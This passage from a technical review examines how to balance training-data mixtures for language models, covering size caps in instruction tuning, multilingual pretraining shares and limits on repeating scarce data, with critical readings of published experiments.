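| Cap K | Unseen categories | New tasks, familiar categories | Tasks in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 63.7 | 42.2 | 47.0 |
| 256 | 63.5 | 41.7 | 46.8 |
| 512 | 63.1 | 41.6 | 46.6 |
| 1,024 | 62.4 | 41.9 | 47.2 |
| 2,048 | 62.4 | 41.3 | 47.5 |
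| 4,096 | 64.5 | 42.0 | 46.9 |
| 8,192 | 62.2 | 41.9 | 47.0 |
| 16,384 | 62.9 | 41.6 | 46.8 |
| 1,000,000 (in effect, no cap) | 61.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |

The run without an effective cap came last in all three columns. Iyer and colleagues conclude that a cap matters but that its exact value makes little difference below about 4,000. They chose 4,096, which had the highest average.

The cap of 4,096 probably did best by luck, since the caps on either side of it scored about 2 points lower on unseen categories. Much of that difference comes from one test, detecting stereotypes, where zero-shot scores varied between 47.9 and 60.2 with no clear relation to the cap. Without that test, the capped runs average between 63.7 and 65.3 on unseen categories, and the uncapped run averages 62.6. Most of the remaining gap comes from word analogies, where the uncapped model scored 8.8 zero-shot and the capped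 ones scored between 11.7 and 17.2. So the experiment supports a small benefit from capping, perhaps 1 to 3 points, which may depend heavily on the choice of test tasks.

It also shows that very low caps can be safe. At K = 512, 97% of the datasets had reached the cap, so training sampled nearly all tasks equally. Lowering K to 128 slightly improved results on unseen categories. Equal sampling had been the worst rule for T5, but T5's run was long and its pool included small tasks that the model could overfit. Iyer's run used only about 2 billion tokens, spread over far more tasks. The model had also finished its general pretraining, so equal sampling did not deprive it of web text.

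### When many small tasks form one large collection

A collection of many small datasets can dominate the training mix even when each dataset is capped. Iyer and colleagues took their tasks from several older collections. If they had sampled by size, 71% of the examples would have come from Super-NaturalInstructions, even though its creators had limited every task to 6,500 examples. PromptSource, the collection behind T0, would have supplied 18% and FLAN 5%. Lowering the cap would not solve this, because Super-NaturalInstructions has by far the most tasks.

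Each collection also has its own way of phrasing instructions and answers, so a model trained mostly on one of them may become used to a single format. The researchers therefore set the share of each collection directly and compared ten divisions. They chose one with 45% PromptSource, 25% Super-NaturalInstructions and 20% FLAN:

| Test | Zero-shot, shares by size | Zero-shot, chosen shares | Five-shot, shares by size | Five-shot, chosen shares |
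|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN, unseen categories | 79.2 | 88.8 | 74.4 | 83.6 |
| PromptSource, unseen categories | 75.2 | 73.5 | 79.7 | 85.0 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions, unseen categories | 52.4 | 54.5 | 61.8 | 62.2 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions, familiar categories | 69.3 | 63.0 | 61.4 | 57.5 |
| Reasoning | 2.7 | 2.5 | 23.4 | 13.1 |

These changes are larger than any effect of the caps. Scores on unseen FLAN tasks rose by more than 9 points, while the five-shot reasoning score fell by almost half. Iyer and colleagues advise developers with other goals, such as building models that write out their reasoning, to choose different shares. Some held-out tasks are also more similar to the training data than others. An unseen category from FLAN still looks like the rest of FLAN, so a larger FLAN share may help by teaching its format.

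Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, report a larger effect from balancing. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 model on a similar pool of about 1,800 tasks, then removed one part of their method at a time. Their tests included two that were outside the training data, MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (23 difficult tasks). Removing what they call mixture balancing lowered the zero-shot score from 50.3 to 45.4 on MMLU and from 26.2 to 15.1 on BIG-Bench Hard, but only from 73.8 to 71.2 on tasks in the mixture.

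Balancing here means setting the shares of whole collections, as Iyer's team did, so the result is not direct evidence about size caps. The description of the ablation also doesn't specify which shares replaced the tuned ones, so it is unclear what the balanced mixture was better than. The replacement shares might have been equal, though in a separate experiment the researchers who ran the ablation found that equal shares scored only 0.8 points lower than tuned ones on MMLU (47.3 against 48.1). Shares proportional to size would have been more lopsided and could explain the bigger loss in the ablation, but this is a guess.

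The tests add to the uncertainty. Longpre and colleagues set the shares by leaving out one collection at a time, ranking the collections by their effect on MMLU, and then using their own judgement. MMLU had already influenced the mixture when they tested it on MMLU. BIG-Bench Hard played no part in the ranking, but its zero-shot score was unstable. The score also dropped to about 18 when they removed either of two other parts of the method, and a model trained only on the older FLAN data scored 28.1, higher than the complete version. The ablation is good evidence that a poor division between collections can greatly lower scores on unseen tasks, but it doesn't show which division is poor.

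### How many examples each task needs

Capping a dataset does little harm if the model would learn little about other tasks from the extra examples. Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model on up to 757 English tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and testing it on 119 tasks from other categories. The score rose by a roughly constant amount each time they doubled the number of training tasks, and was still rising at 757. When they varied the number of examples per task, the score levelled off at 64 examples.

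Sixty-four examples per task is about 2% of the collection's average of 3,106, and all 757 tasks together come to only 48,448 examples. Training on more tasks could also make up for a smaller model. The large version of T5, trained on 757 tasks, scored about the same as the 3-billion-parameter version trained on 128 (48.0 against 48.4).

A strict cap would therefore hardly have lowered the score in Wang's experiment. It is less clear that a cap would have helped, because the score levelled off with more examples and did not fall. Wang and colleagues mention longer training and a risk of overfitting as reasons to avoid adding more.

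The figure of 64 does not apply to every set-up. Renduchintala, Bhatia and Ramakrishnan (2024), in *SMART*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on samples from the 1,840 tasks of the Flan Collection. With equal sampling across tasks, the average score on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard was 42.1 with 100,000 examples (about 54 per task) and 46.3 with 400,000 (about 217 per task). Training on all 17.6 million examples raised it to 49.0. Each run made one pass over its data, so larger samples also meant longer training, which may explain some of the gain. A few examples may be enough to teach a model to follow instructions, while improving its performance on exam questions may take many more.

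### Shares based on similarity

Renduchintala and colleagues developed a rule that ignores dataset size altogether and looks at how similar the tasks are. Equal sampling would give too much weight to a group of fifty nearly identical tasks, for example. Their method, SMART, works as follows:

1. A separate model converts every prompt into a list of numbers, so that similar prompts get similar numbers. The average over a task's prompts represents the task.
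2. The program picks tasks one by one. At each step it takes the task that adds most to a score, which rises with the task's similarity to the whole collection and falls with its similarity to tasks already picked.
3. If a task added g to the score, its number of examples is proportional to 1 + g + g²/2.
4. Within each task, the program picks examples that represent the task well instead of drawing them at random.

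The table compares SMART with three other ways of dividing the same budget, including the shares Longpre's team tuned by hand. The scores are Llama 2's averages over MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

| Examples | Proportional | Equal | Hand-tuned shares | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 38.1 | 36.3 | 40.1 | 39.8 |
| 50,000 | 39.1 | 41.0 | 41.5 | 43.0 |
| 100,000 | 41.2 | 42.1 | 43.2 | 45.0 |
| 200,000 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.7 | 46.7 |
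| 400,000 | 46.0 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 47.7 |

Equal sampling beat proportional sampling at four of the five budgets, but by less than half a point at the two largest. For Mistral, another 7-billion-parameter model, proportional sampling was ahead at three of four budgets. The differences may be small partly because many of these tasks come from Super-NaturalInstructions, whose creators had already limited the size of its tasks, leaving little imbalance between them to correct. The comparison did not include a size cap, so it does not show how one would have performed against SMART.

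SMART's lead in the table is less secure than it looks. The researchers chose its scoring functions by comparing results on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, which they also used for the final comparison. The method also selects individual examples, so its gains may not come from the share it gives each task. On Mistral, it beat both proportional and equal sampling at three of four budgets, but its lead over the better of the two was at most about 0.6 points. At the other budget, it came last of the four methods.

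Developers who care about a particular test can still benefit from choosing each task's share of the training mixture to suit it. *Foundational Autoraters* (2024) describes a model that grades other models' answers. Its developers briefly fine-tuned the model on each training task alone, measured how this affected the results they wanted to improve, and reweighted the mixture accordingly. After 5,000 steps on the new mixture, the model scored 87.0% on RewardBench, a test for such graders. Their earlier model had scored 86.0% with about 25 times as much data. The new model also still performed well on their other held-out tasks. But in early trials, RewardBench scores had correlated only weakly with scores on those tasks, so a mixture that suits one unseen task may not help much with another.

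SMART's results are also weak evidence that the mixture matters less for stronger models. At budgets of up to 200,000 examples, the gap between the best and worst of the four methods was 5 to 7 points for Falcon (the weakest of the three models), 3 to 4 for Llama 2, and less than 2 for Mistral (the strongest). A model that already does well on these tests may have less to gain from a better mixture. But the researchers also used a lower learning rate for Mistral, so fine-tuning probably changed it less whatever the mixture. Falcon was also tested only on MMLU. All three models date from 2023, and today's are far more capable.

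### Does variety explain the gains?

If caps help with unseen tasks, it is probably because they make the training data more varied. Several experiments support the idea that variety matters. Wei and colleagues found that FLAN's average score on three held-out clusters of tasks rose as they added other clusters to the training data. Longpre and colleagues trained models on between 8 and 1,873 tasks, always including the familiar tasks they would test. Scores on those familiar tasks peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined slightly, as each new task took up part of the training. Scores on MMLU, which was unseen, kept rising in all but the smallest model.

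The number of tasks is a poor measure of variety. Super-NaturalInstructions supplies roughly 85% of the tasks in the Flan Collection, but removing it from an equally weighted mixture lowered the MMLU score by only 0.5 points, while removing the part from T0's collection lowered it by 2.6 points. In the FLAN experiment, adding the sentiment analysis cluster barely helped.

Renduchintala and colleagues found that, with a budget of 200,000 examples, training on 16 tasks picked by SMART gave slightly better results than using SMART to spread the same budget over all 1,840 tasks. The 16 tasks reached nearly 97% of the score from training on the whole Flan Collection. The tasks SMART picked early were mostly traditional ones such as question answering and summarisation, while the last ones mostly involved executing small programs. Under proportional and equal sampling, by contrast, adding tasks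 kept improving the score. The researchers found the best number of tasks by looking at test results, and their method offers no way to predict it.

Aribandi and colleagues had less success choosing tasks. They fine-tuned models on pairs of task families to see which families helped others, and selected 48 tasks from the four most promising families. A model pretrained with those tasks scored 76.4 on SuperGLUE after fine-tuning, compared with 76.1 for a model pretrained on web text alone. Random sets of 55 tasks averaged 77.0, and all 107 tasks gave 79.9. The 107 tasks include SuperGLUE itself, so some of the full collection's advantage may come from having already trained on the test tasks rather than from variety.

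The same experiments show interference that no cap can remove. Aribandi and colleagues gave the two task families in each pair equal shares, so neither could dominate. The score for answering questions from memory still fell from 14.7 to 7.8 when the model also trained on summarisation, although the amount of question-answering data was the same. It rose to 16.5 when the other family was commonsense reasoning. The choice of partner language hardly mattered in Shaham's translation experiments when data was plentiful, but the choice of partner seems to matter much more when the tasks differ in kind.

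A small model may also lack the capacity for a wide range of tasks. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning on about 40 tasks improved results on unseen tasks for models with 68 billion or more parameters but worsened them for models with 8 billion or fewer. They suggest that the training tasks filled the smaller models' capacity. But Wang's and Longpre's teams found that 3-billion-parameter models kept improving on unseen tasks as the number of training tasks rose into the hundreds, so small size alone does not prevent such gains.

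Variety of format may matter as much as variety of task. T0 was trained on many datasets with many different wordings, but it scored only 32.3 on the unseen tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, compared with 30.2 for a similar model without instruction tuning. A model of the same size that Wang and colleagues trained on instructions in the same style as the test scored 62.0. They suspect that the difference in style lowered T0's score.

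Longpre and colleagues measured the effect of format more directly by changing the proportion of few-shot prompts in the training data. Removing them all lowered the few-shot MMLU score from 52.4 to 38.7. Making as little as 5% of the training data few-shot also markedly improved zero-shot results. Above 5%, the exact share mattered little, and the best results came from shares anywhere between 10% and 90%.

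## Multilingual pretraining experiments

Language models learn most of their knowledge and skills in pretraining, from hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, and English usually supplies more of that text than any other language. Developers who want a model to work in many languages have to decide whether to down-sample English and how evenly to divide the remaining tokens among the other languages.

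Many researchers expect some loss however they balance the data, because of the "curse of multilinguality". If a model's size is fixed, adding languages at first helps low-resource languages through transfer, but after a certain point performance gets worse in both low-resource and high-resource languages.

### Displacement and interference

Training on English can hurt a model's performance on another language in two ways. In a training run of fixed length, each English token displaces a token in some other language. English can also interfere with a language that keeps all its data, because the two compete for the model's capacity. Longer training can make up for displacement, while interference calls for a larger model or some way of keeping the languages apart.

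With a fixed token budget, raising the share of English also cuts the data for every other language, so an experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes. Foroutan and colleagues therefore trained models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages from mC4 in two sets of runs. In the first, the budget was 100 billion tokens and the English share ranged from 0% to 100%. In the second, the models always saw about 90 billion tokens of the other languages, and English was added on top until it made up 60% of the mixture. The table shows how each setup affected Swahili.

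| English share | Total tokens, fixed budget | Swahili tokens, fixed budget | Total tokens, English added on top | Swahili tokens, English added on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 billion | 897 million | 112 billion | 1,005 million |
| 40% | 100 billion | 672 million | 148 billion | 996 million |
| 60% | about 100 billion | 431 million | 224 billion | 1,005 million |

With the fixed budget, the average loss on the other languages barely moved until English reached about 40%, and it rose once English made up half the data or more. When the researchers added English without reducing the other languages' data, the loss stayed about the same even at 60% English. This suggests that the harm at 60% in the fixed-budget runs came from displacing data in the other languages. Both model sizes showed this pattern.

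The fixed-budget result is also surprising. At an English share of 40%, the other languages had 40% fewer tokens, with almost no drop in performance. Either transfer from English made up for the missing text, or that text would have added little.

These encouraging results have limits. The run with 60% English used twice as many tokens as the one with 20%, so for a developer who cannot train for longer, adding English still displaces data in other languages. The extra training steps may also have hidden some interference. The loss is a weighted average over 29 languages, which could hide harm to a small one such as Haitian Creole.

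The researchers also tested whether the high-resource language has to be English. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on Slavic languages and languages in Cyrillic script, along with English, Russian or an equal mix of both. English and Russian worked about equally well when either made up at most 50% of the training data. From 60%, when little text in the smaller languages was left, Russian worked slightly better. The mix of both gave the lowest loss overall.

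### Which languages help each other

Longpre and colleagues measured interference more directly. Their scaling law, ATLAS, draws on 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. If a model trained equally on two languages needs D tokens to match one trained on the target language alone for d tokens, the transfer score described earlier can be written as

score = (2d − D) / d

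Only half of D is in the target language, so a negative score means that the bilingual model needed more text in that language than a model trained on it alone. Displacement does not affect the score, because the bilingual model can train for as long as it needs to match the monolingual model. Taken at face value, the average scores mean that the bilingual model needed about 20% more text in the target language when the languages had different scripts (−0.39) and about 12% more when they had a common script (−0.23).

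Related languages do much better than these averages. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese help one another, as do Swedish and Norwegian, and Indonesian and Malay. The benefit is about equal in both directions for French and Spanish and for Russian and Ukrainian, but very unequal for Chinese and Farsi. Urdu and Pashto show strong interference with all the other languages.

English was most often among a target language's five best partners, followed by French (for 16 of 30 target languages), Spanish (13) and, unexpectedly, Hebrew (11). But the researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results. The estimates were good but imperfect, so a single odd result such as Hebrew's deserves some caution.

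The scaling law also shows that a language's loss depends on the text in other languages. A version that predicted the loss from model size and the amount of text in that language explained 70% of the variation between multilingual runs. Adding the amount of text in all other languages raised this to 98%. For mixtures unlike those used to fit the law, it also mattered which languages the other text was in, and separate terms for the main partner languages raised the explained variation from 66% to 82%.

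*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* reports interference in a simpler test of two 750-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia. One was trained on English alone, and the other on the same amount of English plus three other languages. The multilingual model was worse at predicting English text.

These results seem to conflict with those of Foroutan's team, who found no harm from extra English, but the experiments made different comparisons. Longpre's team and Gamayun's developers compared multilingual models with single-language models, while Foroutan's team added English to models that already handled 29 other languages. Sharing a model among languages may hurt performance, with more English adding little to the harm. English is also better to train alongside than most languages, so an average over all language pairs makes it look worse than it is.

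Instead of changing the mixture, someone who cares about only one language can take a finished multilingual model and continue training it on that language alone. In Longpre's experiments with 2-billion-parameter models, this beat training from scratch until the run reached 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Few low-resource languages have near that much text. The comparison leaves out the cost of training the multilingual model, so it applies mainly to people who can get one for free.

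### What adding languages costs

To estimate the curse of multilinguality, Longpre's team trained models on different numbers of languages in equal shares and fitted the formula

L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

Here K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other letters are constants. The middle term is the loss due to limited capacity, and the last is the loss due to limited data.

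The fitted value of φ is positive (0.11), so a model of a given size does worse as languages are added. The value of ψ is negative (−0.04), so each language needs slightly less text of its own when there are more languages to learn from.

Suppose a developer multiplies the number of languages by r and wants to keep the loss unchanged. One way is to keep both terms constant, which requires

- r^(φ/α) times as many parameters
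- r^(ψ/β) times as many tokens per language
- r^(1 + ψ/β) times as many tokens in total

The researchers estimate that training on four times as many languages would take 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens. These estimates imply exponents of about 0.24 for parameters and 0.73 for tokens, so doubling the number of languages would take about 18% more parameters and 66% more tokens.

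Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it grows as r^0.97. Training on four times as many languages takes about 3.8 times the computation. By this estimate, transfer between languages almost exactly offsets the extra capacity they need, and the computation per language hardly changes.

Equal shares are unusual in practice. Foroutan and colleagues tested more typical mixtures by training 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, with English fixed at 40%. They divided the remaining 60 billion tokens among 25 to 400 other languages, either in proportion to the size of each language's dataset or by temperature sampling with a temperature of 3.3.

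| Other languages | English loss, proportional | English loss, T = 3.3 | Tokens for the 25 largest, proportional | Tokens for the 25 largest, T = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 60 billion | 60 billion |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 | 55.8 billion | 40.2 billion |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 55.1 billion | 30.5 billion |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 | 55.0 billion | 25.3 billion |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 55.0 billion | 22.1 billion |

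Under proportional sampling, adding 375 languages had no visible effect on English or the other large languages, because the added languages took only 5 billion of the 60 billion tokens. The 200 smallest received about 10 million tokens between them. With so little data, the added languages could hardly harm the others, but the model could hardly learn them either. The result shows that a developer can safely include hundreds of languages in small amounts, but not that one model can serve them all well.

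At T = 3.3, tokens for the 25 largest languages fell by nearly two thirds as the number of languages grew, and loss on the established languages rose by up to about 0.1. The researchers repeated the experiment, this time holding the earlier languages' data fixed whenever they added new ones. Loss rose less, so the displacement of the earlier languages' data caused at least part of the harm.

English test scores were 49% to 50% with proportional sampling and 42% to 44% without it. The researchers suggest that English benefits from related languages such as German and French, which get more text under proportional sampling. But the gap was already 7 points with 25 languages, when the two English losses were almost identical. Transfer that improved English this much should also have lowered the loss, so the gap may have another cause.

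### Flatter shares in larger models

Chung and colleagues compared UniMax with temperature sampling on models with 1.2 billion, 3.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained on a filtered version of mC4, using an eighth of the budget at which temperature sampling with T = 3.33 repeats the smallest languages over 100 times. At this smaller budget, T = 3.33 still repeats those languages roughly a dozen times.

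Under proportional sampling, the loss on new text was much higher in Yoruba, the language with the least data, than in English, and using larger models did little to close the gap. At temperature T = 3.33, the smallest model showed no obvious overfitting on Yoruba, the middle one showed a little, and the largest overfitted clearly. The smallest model also began to overfit, after about 300,000 steps, when it was trained for four times as many steps. Earlier teams chose their temperatures using smaller models or shorter runs, so they could easily have missed this problem. With UniMax, limited here to one pass over each language's data, the gap between Yoruba and English closed without any sign of overfitting.

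The researchers then fine-tuned the models to answer questions in nine languages, using the TyDi QA benchmark. The table averages their published scores for the five languages with the most pretraining text (English, Russian, Arabic, Finnish and Korean) and the four with the least (Indonesian, Bengali, Telugu and Swahili).

| Parameters | Larger languages, T = 1 | Larger languages, T = 3.33 | Larger languages, UniMax | Smaller languages, T = 1 | Smaller languages, T = 3.33 | Smaller languages, UniMax |
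|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 78.5 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 85.6 | 86.5 |
| 3.7 billion | 80.2 | 80.5 | 80.8 | 84.3 | 87.1 | 88.0 |
| 13 billion | 81.6 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 85.5 | 87.5 | 88.5 |

Sampling languages more evenly clearly helped the smaller ones, and the larger ones lost about half a point at most. English's share of the training data fell the most, from nearly half under proportional sampling to about 1% under UniMax, yet the 13-billion-parameter model's English score fell only from 79.1 to 78.1. Chung and colleagues attribute this to transfer from the other languages. As models grew, the smaller languages' gain from using T = 3.33 instead of T = 1 shrank from 3.5 points to 2, which fits the finding of Shaham's team that larger translation models need less upsampling.

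The evidence for UniMax over T = 3.33 is weaker. Its advantage on the smaller languages was about one point, and most of that came from Bengali, which gained between 2 and 3 points at each model size. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the two rules tied at 85.5% in the largest model, with proportional sampling at 85.1%. But UniMax had the best average at all three sizes in a translation test with only 1,000 training examples per language pair. Each rule also determined the model's vocabulary, so some of the differences may come from how the model splits words.

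These tests do not show whether UniMax's limit on repetition caused the gains. Swahili, the smallest language in TyDi QA, ranks 62nd of 107 by amount of text, so the test leaves out the languages that temperature sampling repeats most. Allowing UniMax 1, 5 or 10 passes also made little difference to the smallest model's average score (82.2, 81.5 and 81.8). The gains could instead come from moving training time from English to medium-sized languages such as Bengali.

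### When balancing did not pay

Gamayun kept proportional sampling because high-resource languages, in this case English and Russian, were the priority. The paper reports that temperature sampling and UniMax both worsened performance on these languages and improved it on low-resource ones, although its perplexity table shows the improvement only for temperature sampling. If low-resource languages had been the priority, the same table could have justified a temperature of 3.33.

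In one experiment, a multilingual model benefited from training on less English early in the run. It trained first on a mixture with about 37% English and later on one with about 70%, while another model had over 70% English from the start. The first model was initially worse at English, but it caught up after the switch and stayed ahead in the other languages.

A South African project provides a clearer case against balancing. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (Lombard, Mawere et al., 2026) describes a 125-million-parameter model for the country's eleven official written languages. The training corpus has 3.8 billion tokens, of which 65% are Afrikaans, 19% English, 8.4% isiZulu, 4.0% isiXhosa and 0.02% isiNdebele. The team also trained a version with Afrikaans and English capped at 25% each, expecting this to help the other nine languages, all of which are Bantu.

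The table compares the two versions after fine-tuning on one language at a time. The scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives each category equal weight.

| Task | Language | Natural shares | Capped shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying news by topic | English | 63.5 | 55.4 |
| Classifying news by topic | isiXhosa | 73.2 | 64.8 |
| Finding names in text | isiXhosa | 48.4 | 39.2 |
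| Finding names in text | isiZulu | 26.1 | 18.7 |
| Finding names in text | Setswana | 38.9 | 29.8 |

The capped version was worse in every row, and also when the researchers fine-tuned on several languages together. Most of the other tests were too hard for either version. On reading comprehension, inference and mathematics, for instance, both scored close to chance, so those results are not evidence for either mixture. The researchers did not test the capped version on text generation.

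The 8-point fall in isiXhosa is hard to attribute to the language's share of the data, which the caps should have increased. The amount of data is a likelier cause. The nine Bantu languages have 594 million tokens in total. If the researchers reached the 25% caps by discarding text, about 1.2 billion tokens would remain, less than a third of the corpus. Five passes over the reduced corpus, as for the main model, would also mean less than a third of the training. Lombard and colleagues conclude that keeping as much good text as possible mattered more than balance.

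If that is what happened, the experiment is better evidence about the effect of discarding text than about the effect of changing each language's share of the training data. Sampling Afrikaans and English less often, while keeping all their text and the full length of training, might have given a different result. The capped corpus would also have been far from balanced, with isiZulu, isiXhosa and Sesotho together supplying about 48% of it and the six smallest languages only 2% combined.

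### Giving small languages more of the model

Changing the mixture addresses displacement. To address interference, a developer can instead reserve part of the model for small languages. Tarun, Meister and Bosselut (2026), in *Overcoming Data Imbalances with Expert Selection Biases*, do this in sparse models, where a component called the router picks a few experts for each token. Their method, COAX, works as follows:

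1. Assign each language a set of preferred experts. A small language can get a larger share of the experts than its share of the data. Swahili, with 0.85% of the tokens, might get 4 experts out of 128, or about 3%.
2. During training, add a small constant to the router's scores for those experts whenever the token comes from that language.
3. Let the router pick the experts with the highest scores. An expert outside the set can still win if its own score is high enough.
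4. After training, remove the constant, so the finished model does not need to know which language it is reading.

The models had up to 10.6 billion parameters and were trained on 86% English, 10% Korean, 2.7% Urdu and 0.85% Swahili. COAX lowered the loss on Swahili by 0.3% to 0.55%, depending on model size, and on Urdu by 0.1% to 0.3%. The Korean and English losses changed by about 0.1% or less. COAX also worked as designed inside the model, where switching off Swahili's four preferred experts in each layer doubled the Swahili loss. In an ordinary model, switching off the four experts that Swahili used most raised it by only 9%.

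In a second mixture with eight languages, the researchers divided the experts into just two groups, one for English and one for all the others. This worked at least as well in six of the eight languages as having a separate group for each language. Apparently, English interfered with the small languages more than they interfered with one another.

However, COAX removed little interference. In the largest model, ordinary training would need only 2.7% more tokens to match COAX's average loss. Some interference may remain because COAX does not separate the parts of the model outside the experts. But a stricter version that confined each language to its own experts did no better on average than ordinary training.

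Cutting the amount of English data did not give the small languages the same gains as COAX. Upsampling the small languages helped when combined with COAX, and adding COAX to upsampling brought further improvement. One would expect this if upsampling gives a language more training and COAX gives it more room in the model. The evidence is limited to loss because the models were too small and too briefly trained to show clear differences on the usual multilingual tests.

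### Noisy text as a rival explanation

A flatter mixture may do worse because of poor data rather than the balance itself. Text collected for low-resource languages is often poor, and raising a dataset's share of the mixture also raises the share of its bad text. Chung and colleagues cite an audit of the Marathi portion of mC4, in which only 40% of the documents were well-formed Marathi, 50% were in other languages, and 10% were not language at all. If a developer gave this dataset 1% of the mixture, well-formed Marathi would make up only about 0.4%.

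The problem is much worse for some languages than others. Chung's team discarded documents whose language a classifier could not identify with at least 95% confidence. This removed 6% of mC4 overall, but 86% of the Welsh documents, 85% of the Sindhi and 84% of the Luxembourgish. A developer who uses rules based on dataset sizes without first cleaning the text will therefore overestimate how much real text such languages have, and underestimate how often a given share of the training mix repeats it.

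Foroutan and colleagues think noise explains why temperature sampling still did some harm when they held the earlier languages' data fixed. That is plausible, but they did not vary text quality. The added languages also took up capacity, and the model's ready-made vocabulary may have suited many of them badly.

Gamayun's developers found web pages full of advertisements, broken formatting and other junk, especially in languages other than English. They trained some models on English and Russian and others on English and Chinese, with the same English text. Adding more Russian text steadily improved performance in Russian, while adding more Chinese text stopped helping after a certain point and harmed performance in English more than adding Russian did. They blame the quality of the Chinese text. But Chinese also differs from English in both script and language family, and Longpre's team found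 less transfer between such languages. Russian has a different script from English but belongs to the same language family, so the comparison cannot rule out language distance as the cause.

Noise is a less convincing explanation for the South African result. Lombard and colleagues had already removed duplicates and filtered out 23% of the remaining words, including nearly all the text from one source. The capped version also did worse in English, which noisy Bantu text could harm only indirectly. The loss of so much Afrikaans and English data is a simpler explanation.

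A direct test would compare models trained on the same shares with clean and noisy versions of the small datasets, to see whether cleaning removes the harm from flatter shares. The closest comparison is by Chung and colleagues, who trained two models with UniMax, one on the original mC4 and one on a version with stricter language filtering and newer web pages. Average accuracy on the sentence-inference test was 77.6% with the original and 77.7% with the new version. Cleaning therefore made little difference on that test, but the test does not cover most of the small languages where the filter removed the most text.

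## Studies of how often scarce data can be repeated

Raising a small dataset's share too far makes the model overfit. Developers need to estimate where overfitting begins, whether they are setting UniMax's pass limit or choosing shares by hand.

Studies of pretraining usually call the scarce dataset the target and the abundant text mixed with it generic. In these terms, the earlier formula for the repetition count becomes

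r = h × D_total / D_target

where h is the target's share of the mixture, D_total is the number of tokens in the whole run and D_target is the number of distinct target tokens.

Suppose a developer has 50 million target tokens and wants to train on each one 15 times in a run of 10 billion tokens. The target text then supplies 750 million tokens, or 7.5% of the run.

### Repeating a single corpus

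A common rule of thumb is that scarce data can be used for about four passes. It comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), who trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters on parts of a single web corpus, repeating all of the training data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion distinct tokens.

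They also fitted a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. By this formula, four passes are worth about 3.7U fresh tokens, 16 passes are worth about 10.5U, and no number of passes is worth more than 16U. The formula cannot represent harm from repetition, but the loss rose partway through training in some runs, including those with 44 passes.

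Repeated text is nearly as good as new text for up to about four passes. Further passes can still help, which matters more to a developer who has no new text. When Muennighoff and colleagues limited the data to 100 million tokens, the lowest loss came after roughly 20 to 60 passes, in models 20 to 60 times larger than would make sense for a single pass.

### Repeating one part of a mixture

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) repeated only the target text and mixed it with generic text that never ran out. They carried out more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. The main experiments combined 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German with English web text. Other experiments used French, Swahili, mathematics, Wikipedia, scientific papers or high-quality web pages as the target.

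The repetition count that gave the lowest loss on new target text rose as training got longer, reaching 15 to 20. When target data made up too much of the training mix, the loss fell and then rose sharply. The rise began at about the same repetition count whether the repetition came from a large share of target data, a small dataset or a long run.

Sedova and colleagues contrast their 15 to 20 passes with the four-pass rule and conclude that generic text makes a model far more tolerant of repetition. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because four passes is roughly where repeated text stops being as good as new text, while 15 to 20 is where the loss is lowest. The lowest loss can also come late without generic text. When Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) trained models on 200 million tokens of Arabic alone in *Mix, Don't Tune*, the loss was lowest after 69 passes with 150 million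 parameters and after 27 with 380 million.

There is more direct evidence in Wang and Kanamori (2026), *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*. They trained a 50-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens of formal mathematics and code, with different amounts of generic text:

| Passes over the target | Target share | Generic tokens | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
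| 8 | 80% | 0.2 billion | 0.795 |
| 8 | 20% | 3.2 billion | 0.748 |
| 16 | 80% | 0.4 billion | 0.788 |
| 16 | 40% | 2.4 billion | 0.748 |
| 32 | 80% | 0.8 billion | 0.978 |

For the same number of passes, more generic text lowered the target loss by 0.04 to 0.05. The runs with more generic text were also longer and used a different learning-rate schedule, which may explain part of the gain. The run in the last row used the same total of 4 billion tokens as those in the second and fourth rows, so training length alone cannot explain its much higher loss.

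One explanation is that generic text discourages memorisation. Storing the exact wording of a German page does not help a model predict an English page it has never seen. A steady supply of new pages therefore favours more general patterns, some of which also apply to the target.

Larger models overfitted sooner in the German experiments but still did better. When 100 million German tokens were repeated to make up 20% of the training data, the loss of the larger models eventually rose, while that of the smallest ones levelled off or kept falling. For any length of training, the larger models had the lower loss if each model used its best share of German data. A model with 539 million parameters and 50 million distinct German tokens averaged 38.8% on seven tests translated into German, about the same as the 38.6% averaged by a model with 101 million parameters and a billion German tokens.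 Several of these scores were close to chance, so the tests are a weaker guide than the loss.

### Repeating the best text or accepting more of it

Developers can sometimes choose how scarce their data is. If they score web pages for quality, they can keep only the top 1% and repeat it often, or include lower-scoring pages and repeat the data less.

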